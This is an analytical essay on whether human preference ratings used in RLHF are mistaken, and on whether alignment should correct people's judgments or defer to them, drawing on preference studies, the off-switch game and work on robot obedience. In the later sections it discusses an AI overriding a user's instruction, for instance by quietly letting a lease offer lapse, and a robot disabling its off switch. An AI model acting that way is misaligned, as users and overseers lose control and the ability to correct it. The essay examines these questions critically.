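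L. Jonathan Cohen used a similar idea to defend ordinary reasoning in "Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?" (1981). Psychologists had run many experiments in which people seemed to reason badly. Cohen replied that theories of good reasoning themselves rest on ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are sound. He concluded that experiments can show that people make mistakes because of an illusion, a distraction or a gap in their knowledge, but not that their basic standards are wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already raised a difficulty for this view in 1980, which is that some people might still accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, after careful reflection.

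If Cohen is right, a developer who calls a widespread preference a mistake has to show that it conflicts with something the raters themselves accept, such as a fact or a principle. If Stich and Nisbett are right, raters might still endorse a mistake after being shown the conflict.

### Asking the same question again

The easiest test is to ask a rater the same question twice. Suppose the rater picks answer A over answer B with probability p each time, independently. The chance that the two choices match is p² + (1 − p)². A rater who picks A half the time will match their earlier choice half the time, and one who picks A 90% of the time will match it 82% of the time. A rater who always picks the flattering answer will match their earlier choice every time. Repetition therefore detects noise, but it can't distinguish a stable mistake from a stable value.

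*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat a set of comparisons between chatbot answers after three days. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the paper tested models only on choices marked "much better". Ten people is a small sample, but one would expect people to waver on close calls. Dropping those choices loses information, since a slight preference for candor over praise may be just what a developer wants to learn about.

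Repeating a judgment also fails to reveal a disturbance that is present both times, such as fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labeled batches of text. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, mainly because of two of the three. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where those two produced more long runs. They had probably started clicking without thinking.

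The time a rater takes is a poor guide to how carefully they judged. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they compared answers. Raters agreed more when they had re-read an answer, but less when they had taken a long time. Long reading times may simply mean that the question was hard. A developer who discarded slow judgments could lose the questions on which people differ.

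Working conditions might push many raters in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained stress may start to favor different answers. Suppose that rested raters choose a soothing answer 45% of the time and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If strained raters supply 60% of the labels, the soothing answer wins 57% of the votes, although it would have lost among rested raters alone. Checks of agreement between raters could miss this problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test their hypothesis but report no experiment on raters.

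### Swapping the order and rewording the question

Few raters would defend preferring an answer because of its position, but they may not notice when they do. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned its position.

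Some judgments change little when two answers are shown in reverse order. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet different people agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each person may have been applying a consistent standard that others did not share.

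Rewording is a harder test to run because a new wording may change the question. If the question stays the same, a large change in the rating suggests that the rater was reacting to the wording rather than the meaning.

### Do ratings reflect preferences at all?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues use repeated and reworded questions to argue that many ratings don't express a preference. They distinguish four types of response, with examples from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people rated chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the raters couldn't see.

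| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer. | The same reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100. | 25 | Discard it or give it less weight. |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54. | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution. |
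| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or the task. | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1. | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters. |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one. | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85. | 1 | Train on it. |

The table covers 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is a share of inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. It is unclear how common inconsistency is, because the paper reports that PRISM raters gave conflicting scores to similar items in 20% of 683 pairs, but an appendix gives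 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs.

The four types also depend on the researchers' view of what people can have preferences about. All 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, which the researchers take as support for their categories. But they had used the type of content to help classify the cases, which largely determined this result. A rater could also have had the same mild opinion of a greeting both times, but put it in the middle of the slider once for "nothing special" and at the top the other time for "nothing wrong".

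Some of the 44 cases may be ratings of two identical answers shown side by side, rather than ratings of the same answer on separate occasions. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), after the first turn of a conversation, participants rated two answers that the same model had generated separately. Short replies such as "You're welcome!" could easily be identical, and a participant who saw two identical answers might have scored them differently just to pick one. Ghafouri and colleagues say the ratings were made on different occasions but don't give the interval between them.

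*PluriHarms* (2026) provides data for the rewording test. Americans rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts seemed to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

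A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one pair is doubtful. One version asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps" without that assurance. Elsewhere in the analysis, a stated safety purpose counts as a real difference in harm. In the reactor pair, raters who knew little about reactors may not have realized that both requests were dangerous. If so, they lacked a fact that a short explanation might supply. For the third pair, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave such different scores, compared with 22% for the security pair and 24% for the reactor pair.

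### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change the verdict on which prompts are harmful. For this they did not use repeated questions. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of the same rater's scores on randomly chosen prompts

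Suppose two raters both have an average variance of 900 on random prompts. The first scores five privacy prompts 70, 75, 80, 75 and 70, for a variance of 14 and a ratio of 0.02. The second scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, for a variance of 1,170 and a ratio of 1.3. The second rater looks inconsistent, but may just have noticed that some privacy questions are harmless and others are dangerous.

The paper reports that filtering out the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of prompts. That figure appears to combine two counts from a simulation in the appendix, which used panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the 18.6% does combine them, filtering out the less consistent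 half changed the verdict on only the 17 prompts, or about 11%.

The paper's summary also reports that filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves. If the halves supply equal numbers of ratings, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The more consistent raters judged content to be more harmful (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings bias the data toward permissiveness. But a filter that removes inconsistent raters could equally be removing people who hold more permissive views. A developer who used it would get a stricter model and might attribute this to better data, even though part of the change reflected a choice about how cautious the model should be. However, raters' age, education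 and politics barely predicted their consistency, so the filter would not obviously exclude a particular demographic group.

Wu's experiments suggest that unreliable labels can do damage that is hard to see. When Wu randomly swapped the winning and losing answers in 10% of training pairs, a reward model's accuracy on other pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the answers in the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more harm than swapping them in the 30% with the clearest winners. Raters probably waver most on close pairs. But these experiments don't show whether a filter based on consistency would find the bad labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

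Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of questions as a routine check, with at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater. This is enough to catch many people who click at random, but not to rank careful raters. With 20 repeats, someone who agrees with their earlier choices 80% of the time could easily score from 62% to 98%. The researchers also accept that consistency does not make a rating valid. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every repeat, even if the developer meant "informative".

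### Hiding a feature

A developer can ask raters which features should count, then remove differences in a feature they called irrelevant and have them vote again. If raters say that length should not matter but change their votes when both answers are equally long, their first votes failed their own standard. The developer should ask before the raters see the pattern in their votes, because afterward they may try to justify it.

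This test can detect a systematic error that repetition would miss. Removing only one feature is hard, though, since shortening an answer usually removes information too. Raters may also call a feature irrelevant because it sounds respectable to say so. For example, few people would admit that they want a chatbot to praise them.

### Supplying the missing fact

One test is to give raters the relevant facts and have them choose again. Suppose a rater picked answer A without knowing about the payroll taxes. If the rater switches to answer B after learning about them, the first choice was probably a mistake. If the rater understands the taxes and still picks A, ignorance doesn't explain the choice, but a weakness for praise still might.

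*LLMAdBench* (2026) shows how to run such a test on a large scale. People compared the same pairs of answers containing advertising, either with or without a label identifying it, so any consistent difference between the two sets of votes should come from the label. When the researchers split the votes into random halves, reliability was high both with the label (0.975) and without it (0.966). A developer therefore can't use reliability to decide which set to trust. The better argument for the labeled votes is that most people want to know when a chatbot is showing them an advertisement.

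Telling raters a new fact can also lead them to guess which answer the researcher hopes for, as may have happened with the raters who learned a tweet's dialect. Stating the fact neutrally, among other details, might reduce this effect. Some facts also become known too late to use in the test, such as whether the bakery survived its first year.

### Asking for reasons

Raters' explanations may not describe the real reasons for their choices. Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of each person's choices, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the person had selected it. People pointed out 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

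One participant chose an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The page then showed the answer the participant had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped answer, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Many pairs may also have been close calls, since participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, but it does not show that their original choices were wrong, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work.

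A developer can still test a stated reason. If a rater says that A was more accurate, the developer can point out the error in A and see whether the vote changes.

### Judging one's own reasons later

Reasons become more useful when raters review them again later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this method in *VariErr NLI* to separate errors from legitimate differences. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.

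At least a month later, the annotators saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation. All other labels stood, even if they conflicted with another label for the same sentences.

One example pairs a statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with a statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. The same annotator later rejected that explanation, presumably because the lowest price doesn't tell us the highest. The label was therefore an error by the annotator's own later judgment, even though two of the other three annotators still accepted the explanation.

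The paper reports self-identified errors in 37.6% of the 500 items. That figure seems to count every item for which someone rejected one of their own explanations. Under the stricter definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors.

The explanations also helped find errors automatically. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 rated most suspicious when given the explanations, 46 were errors. Using the other annotators' votes instead found 47, and random selection would find about 15. Methods that used only the labels and tracked how a model learned them found 18 to 24. An explanation can therefore help show whether a label is defensible, even if it isn't the reason the annotator chose that label.

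An annotator may reject an explanation because it was clumsy, not because the label was wrong. Other people's explanations may also have persuaded some annotators to change their minds. The annotators, graduate students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, were judging what sentences mean. Ordinary raters judging personal advice might be less willing to reject their earlier views.

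Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the data using two definitions of error. When an error meant a label that departed from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, ambiguity reduced the odds by about a third. Annotators therefore still accepted many of their labels that departed from the consensus. The first result is partly circular, because the researchers used patterns in the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous.

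The analysis also shows a weakness in the test. How often people rejected their own labels depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the item. By Chew and colleagues' estimates, a typical annotator would reject about 7% of their labels, while one who was one standard deviation more self-critical would reject about 21%, and one who was one standard deviation less self-critical would reject about 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that whether people reject their own labels depends on their temperament as well as the quality of the label.

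### Checking against a known answer

When a question has a settled answer, a developer can check whether raters chose it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) created such questions by planting errors in good answers. For instance, they removed a condition from a database command, so it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Models then tried to repair the answers, with and without a comment pointing out the problem.

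In some pairs, only the repair made with the comment had worked, so the right choice was clear. An AI judge picked it 81% of the time when a small model had written the repairs, but only 55% when a larger model had. The researchers did not test human raters on these pairs. A developer could mix such pairs into ordinary rating work and count how often people choose the failed repair.

Checking raters' choices against an answer key is the strongest test for factual questions, but it has limits. The key can be wrong, as it was in the faulty coding benchmarks. Choosing an answer with a false claim is a mistake only if the rater was asked for the more accurate answer, because a rater asked for the better answer might have knowingly chosen the kinder one. Most requests for personal advice have no answer key.

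### Seeing whether informed people agree

If people stop disagreeing once they are informed, their disagreement probably involved a mistake. If they still disagree, a difference in values becomes more likely.

In the VariErr data, agreement between annotators was 0.35 at first, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers removed explanations that annotators had written but later rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. The 0.69 is high partly because the other annotators' approval decided which explanations stayed. Even then, items had 1.28 labels on average, so some still had more than one acceptable reading.

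*PluriHarms* reports that harm judgments depend on both the prompt and the rater's perspective, and that models predict these judgments better when they take the individual rater into account. Differences in either values or knowledge would produce this pattern. To separate the two, researchers would have to give raters the same background information and ask them again.

Agreement can also mislead if people give in to a confident colleague or all share a false belief. Anonymous judgments, like those in VariErr, reduce the pressure to conform but don't correct shared false beliefs.

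Some training methods assume that raters should agree. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference. Their method infers that preference from the votes and scores each rater by how well their votes match it. It also gives comparisons more weight in training when reliable raters agree on them. Among five equally reliable raters, a 5–0 vote gets an agreement score of 1, while a 3–2 vote gets 0.03.

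Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training, and they describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary rather than a single correct answer. Their method is well suited to removing careless votes. But a rater who values candor more than most people do will often differ from the inferred preference, and the method will treat those differences as unreliability.

### Five cases compared

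The table applies the tests to five cases from earlier sections. A verdict is firm if a test gave a clear result and no plausible alternative explanation remains.

| Case | What the tests show | Verdict | Is it firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking flattery | Known answers show that people sometimes chose persuasive falsehoods over corrections. For personal advice, people preferred supportive replies, but the experiments did not ask whether they still did after learning about the effects. | A mistake about facts, mostly from lack of knowledge. Undecided for advice. | Firm for facts, not for advice |
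| Preferring long answers | People liked longer answers until they became repetitive. Hiding length is difficult, because shortening an answer also removes detail. | Probably a value when length adds detail, and a mistake when it is padding. | Not firm |
| Faulty coding test | Some tests rejected working fixes because they did not use a name that the task never mentioned. | A mistake in the test. | Firm |
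| Dialect-biased labels | Raters called fewer tweets offensive after learning the dialect, though some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. | Probably a mistake, partly from lack of knowledge. The number of wrong labels is unknown. | Likely, but not firm |
| Disagreement over refusals | Chatbot Arena voters penalized refusals, while HH-RLHF raters penalized compliance with harmful requests. The two groups worked under different conditions, and wording affects some people's judgments of harm. | Undecided between different values, unclear instructions and mistakes about harm. | Not firm |

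## Should alignment correct human judgments or defer to them?

If the developer has good evidence that the rater who praised the bakery plan made a mistake, the obvious next step is to fix the label. The choice between correcting people and deferring to them comes up again after training, when a user talks to the model and when the model acts on the user's behalf. An argument that works at one of these points may fail at another.

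### Three separate decisions

The first decision is whether a developer trains on the ratings as given or first discards, reweights or replaces some of them. The second is what a deployed model says to a user who seems mistaken. If the future baker shares the forecast, the model can praise it or mention the payroll taxes. The third is whether a model may act against an instruction. If the baker tells the model to sign a lease and the model predicts that the bakery will fail, it could sign, openly refuse, or quietly let the offer lapse.

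| Decision | Who judges that there is a mistake | What people can still do about it | Cost if that judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing ratings | The developer, with time for tests and outside advice | Object, and press the developer to retrain the model | Many users get a model with the developer's error |
| Disagreeing with a user | The model, in a single reply | Ignore the advice | The user hears a bad argument |
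| Acting against an instruction | The model, perhaps within seconds | Possibly nothing | The user loses the choice |

Good reasons for changing ratings therefore don't by themselves justify letting a model override its user, and may even count against it. Developers correct ratings because raters' mistakes end up in models, so a model that predicts its user is wrong may be repeating a rater's mistake. A bad decision about training is also easier to reverse than some results of overriding a user, such as a missed lease. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the GPT-4o update that users had rated well.

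Refusing is a smaller step than letting the offer lapse, because the baker learns of the refusal and can sign the lease without the model's help.

### The case for correction

People's choices often fail to get them what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. The person guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense, this person wants box B, and a helper who handed over box A would follow their choice without getting them the diamond.

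Several theories of welfare build on this idea. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in the right state of mind to choose. For decisions about society, he also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

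In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Railton's wording avoids a problem with asking what the informed person would choose for themselves. Someone who knew everything about baking would not need a baking course, but might well want their uninformed self to take one.

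On any of these theories, a rater who would switch to answer B after learning about payroll taxes has a true preference for B, and the developer should train on that.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives further reasons not to take choices at face value. People choose things that harm them, sometimes because of addiction. Some want to control other people or see them suffer. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to expect little, so their modest demands reflect what they are used to rather than what they deserve. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, concludes that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices.

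Correcting each person's preferences would not make people agree. Harsanyi had a theorem about how to combine them. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that an AI system's preferences do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. If the system must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, its goal has to be a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

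Each U on the right measures how good an outcome is for one person, and each w is that person's weight. The theorem does not determine the weights, but Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone with the same chance of being any of these people would choose equal weights.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where those wishes converged. Nobody knows how to calculate this. Yudkowsky later wrote that the proposal was not meant for the first advanced AI anyone builds.

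*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* supports a more modest kind of correction. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they personally like, so a rating is evidence of how well an answer meets a standard. If a rater picks a flattering falsehood as the more truthful answer, the developer can correct the label without claiming to know what the rater really wants. This avoids most of the guesswork in theories of ideal preference, as long as people accept the standard.

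The same paper treats informed preferences as only a partial solution. They can handle changes of mind that come from learning a fact, but people's values also change in other ways. Someone may take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or get used to an oppressive environment. The later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so information cannot determine which an AI system should serve.

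The paper therefore proposes that a general-purpose model should act like a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, and helps with a hard choice without pretending that one option is clearly best. It might try to dissuade a user who is acting out of anger, and might refuse to harm someone else, but it should not take over the user's decisions.

### The case for deference

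Theories of ideal preference assume that removing a person's errors would reveal their underlying preferences. In 2016, the economist Robert Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, called the search for these preferences "preference purification". This approach treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that distorts them. The three argued that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent.

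A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Neither choice has to be a mistake. The customer could know everything about cake and fruit, reason perfectly, and still feel more like eating whichever comes into view first, because logic doesn't determine how much anyone should want cake. If the customer has no preference that holds for both arrangements, anyone who "purifies" the choices into a consistent preference has to supply that preference themselves.

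The same may be true of ratings. Raters may prefer answer A if they notice its warmth first and answer B if they notice the missing taxes first, with no settled underlying view. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes giving people opportunities to get what they want, even if what they want keeps changing. For chatbots, that might mean letting users choose between a gentle assistant and a blunt one.

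Defenders of correction can reply, with good reason, that a developer can't avoid deciding. If raters' choices depend on which answer came first, training on the unadjusted ratings builds an arbitrary effect of display order into the model, while averaging over both orders is already a correction. Correcting the choice in the diamond example doesn't require positing an inner rational agent either, because the person would accept the correction as soon as someone opened the boxes. This reply works best for corrections that people would accept once they knew the facts, and it does little to justify correcting a rater who has heard all the facts and still wavers.

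A second objection concerns paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm others. People usually know their own circumstances better than an outsider does, and an outsider who takes over treats them as less than competent adults, even if the outsider is right.

This objection has much less force against changing a label, because the rater was judging an answer to somebody else's question and loses no freedom when the label changes. It also has little force against telling the baker about payroll taxes, which lets the baker make a better-informed choice. It would have more force against a model that hid encouraging facts to scare the baker off. The objection is strongest when a model acts against an instruction about the user's own life.

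Deference can be harder to define than it looks. Suppose a user asks a model not to send any emails for them after midnight, then at 1 a.m. tells it to send an angry one. Whether the model sends the email or refuses, it follows one instruction and defies the other. The user was probably calmer when giving the first instruction, but could not have foreseen a real emergency. Defenders of correction can fairly point out that "do what the user says" requires a way to decide which instructions count.

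### Who has the right to decide?

Gabriel's case for deference would hold even if a company discovered the true moral theory. Reasonable people would still disagree with the theory, and evidence and argument alone would not persuade them all. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them, which could become a form of domination. Gabriel therefore thinks the central task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their different values.

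He discusses several ways to look for such principles:

- People may already agree on some principles for different reasons. Human rights are his main example, since some people support them because they consider life sacred and others because the rights reduce suffering.
- People could ask what they would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's device for imagining a choice made without knowing one's own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe, and more tentatively that they would want opportunities for human control and special concern for the worst off.
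- People could vote and deliberate, or a system could add up their individual views. Adding up views runs into theorems showing that every method violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

Existing agreement may also be weaker than it looks. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which found that they converged on five themes, including transparency and privacy. But the sets differed on what these themes required, and the largest share came from companies and other private organizations.

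Two other works take a similar approach. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) favors principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a different paper from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, evaluates written principles for AI partly by whether they meet Rawls's requirement that a constitution be acceptable to everyone under its authority.

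This argument supports raw ratings less than it first appears to, because a company's raters are not an electorate, so a majority of them has no special authority over everyone else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a hypothetical in which users are asked whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but the copyright holders could reasonably demand a veto. If most raters fail to notice some kinds of discrimination, giving every rating equal weight can harm the people who do notice. Fairness may then require giving more weight to the people most affected, who also tend to know more about the harm.

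A developer who takes fairness seriously may still correct ratings, but besides being right, they need a process that the people affected could accept.

Defenders of correction can reply that a society may agree on something terrible. Gabriel accepts this, and would not allow a practice that harms or oppresses people just because it has wide local support. People may also never agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. But predicting a hypothetical agreement requires guessing what people would think under better conditions, which is the problem that made ideal preferences controversial.

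### When is it worth asking?

Researchers have worked out some conditions under which a model that can act does better by deferring. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only goal is to benefit a person but which is uncertain what the person values. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or presses the off switch.

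incentive to defer = average of (P(allow) × U) − max(average of U, 0)

P(allow) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The averages are over the values of U that the robot considers possible. The last term is the highest value the robot can expect without asking, so deferring is best when the whole expression is positive.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately yields 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, so a robot on its own should stop. A person who always judged correctly would allow the action only when it was good, and deferring would yield 0.6. If the person instead makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

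value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.8 × e = 0.6 − 1.4e

Asking a person is better than stopping as long as the person's error rate, e, is below about 43%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with U replacing the difference between two scores. At a noise level of 1, the person would wrongly block the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring would yield about 0.34.

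If the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The incentive to defer weakens as the robot becomes more certain. In the table, the payoffs stay at +1 and −2, and only the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good varies.

| Estimated chance that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Deferring is best if the person errs less than |
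|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 43% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.85 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 2% |

A robot that was completely certain of its objective would have no reason to defer to anyone who ever made a mistake. This is sometimes the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

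Whether a robot should defer also depends on the kind of errors the person makes. The researchers prove that when the robot's uncertainty about an action's value follows a bell curve, deferring can be best only if, on average, the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A person who makes random mistakes meets this condition, but someone who reliably approves of whatever is most flattering might not.

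*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in how uncertain to make a robot. A robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful, even though high uncertainty might seem safest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from. Their game has a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. They warn that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch first, learn more, and then decide for itself.

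### When the machine misunderstands the person

The calculations above use the robot's own estimates. Suppose the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 95% when the evidence supports only 60%, and the person errs 10% of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 0.85 and deferring 0.845, so it acts for an expected gain of 0.005. At 60%, acting is worth −0.2 and deferring 0.46, so acting is worse by 0.66.

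Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how a robot might come to be wrong in this way. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot can follow each one or do something else. The person's goals are a set of weights on features of the possible actions, such as cost or speed. The robot does not know the weights but can learn about them from the orders, some of which are mistakes. The researchers measured the benefit of disobedience like this:

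autonomy advantage = average of (reward from the robot's choice − reward from following the order)

If a robot's model of the person is correct, its best strategy never does worse than obeying every order, and it does better unless the person's orders are always the best available. The robot can improve on the latest order because many imperfect orders together reveal more about the person's goals than any one order. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains over simple obedience, although it also learns more slowly. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

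That is a strong argument for disobedience, but it depends on the robot's model of the person. Suppose a shopping robot assumes that its owner cares only about price and delivery time. The owner keeps ordering expensive biscuits because the cheap ones contain nuts and a child in the house is allergic. The robot cannot represent an allergy, so it treats the orders as mistakes and buys the cheap biscuits instead.

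In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out some features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model contained extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Including features the person may not care about is therefore safer than leaving out one that matters.

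Misjudging how often the person errs at random did less damage. It did not affect a robot that chose the weights under which the person's orders were most probable, but it could mislead the robot that would have performed best with a perfect model.

The researchers also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any weights would make that order the best choice. If the model is adequate, the robot should nearly always find such weights. If it often cannot, the person probably cares about something the model leaves out, and the robot should continue to obey. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

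Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". Their numerical results don't carry over to current chatbots, which don't calculate rewards the way the paper's robots do, and real people's mistakes are not just random noise. But the warning about missing values still applies, including to a developer who corrects ratings, because a value the developer hasn't thought of will look like an error. The developer can at least ask the raters about apparent errors before training.

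### "Correct facts, defer on values"

A common compromise is to correct people's factual mistakes but leave their values alone. This works well in the clearest cases, such as correcting a rater who believes a persuasive falsehood but not one who prefers dry humor. However, many judgments mix facts and values.

Suppose two raters have to decide whether a chatbot should answer a question when someone could use the answer to cause harm. Both believe the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, but it is actually 1 in 500.

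| Rater | Would refuse if the risk is above | Verdict before the correction | Verdict after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 1 in 1,000 | Answer | Refuse |
| Less cautious | 1 in 100 | Answer | Answer |

The raters agreed before the correction despite their different values. Once the fact is corrected, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a developer who promised to defer on values has to decide which rater to defer to.

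Choosing which facts to give the rater also involves values. In the bakery example, telling the rater about payroll taxes favors the critical answer. If the user also has enough savings to survive two bad years, telling the rater that would favor the encouraging answer. Nobody can supply every relevant fact, and a developer who thinks candor matters most will probably find the taxes more relevant.

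Some words, such as "offensive," combine a description with a judgment. Some raters who called tweets in African American English offensive did not know how speakers of the dialect use certain phrases. But even a rater who knows the dialect has to decide whether the reaction that counts is that of the author's friends or of any stranger who might read the tweet. Anyone who calls the label a factual error assumes an answer to that question without discussing it.

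No one defers on all values either. Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that a person can be fully informed, reason well and still want to hurt someone. The compromise also does little to help people whose low expectations come from years of deprivation. They may already have every relevant fact, and deferring to their preferences could prolong the unfairness that produced those preferences.

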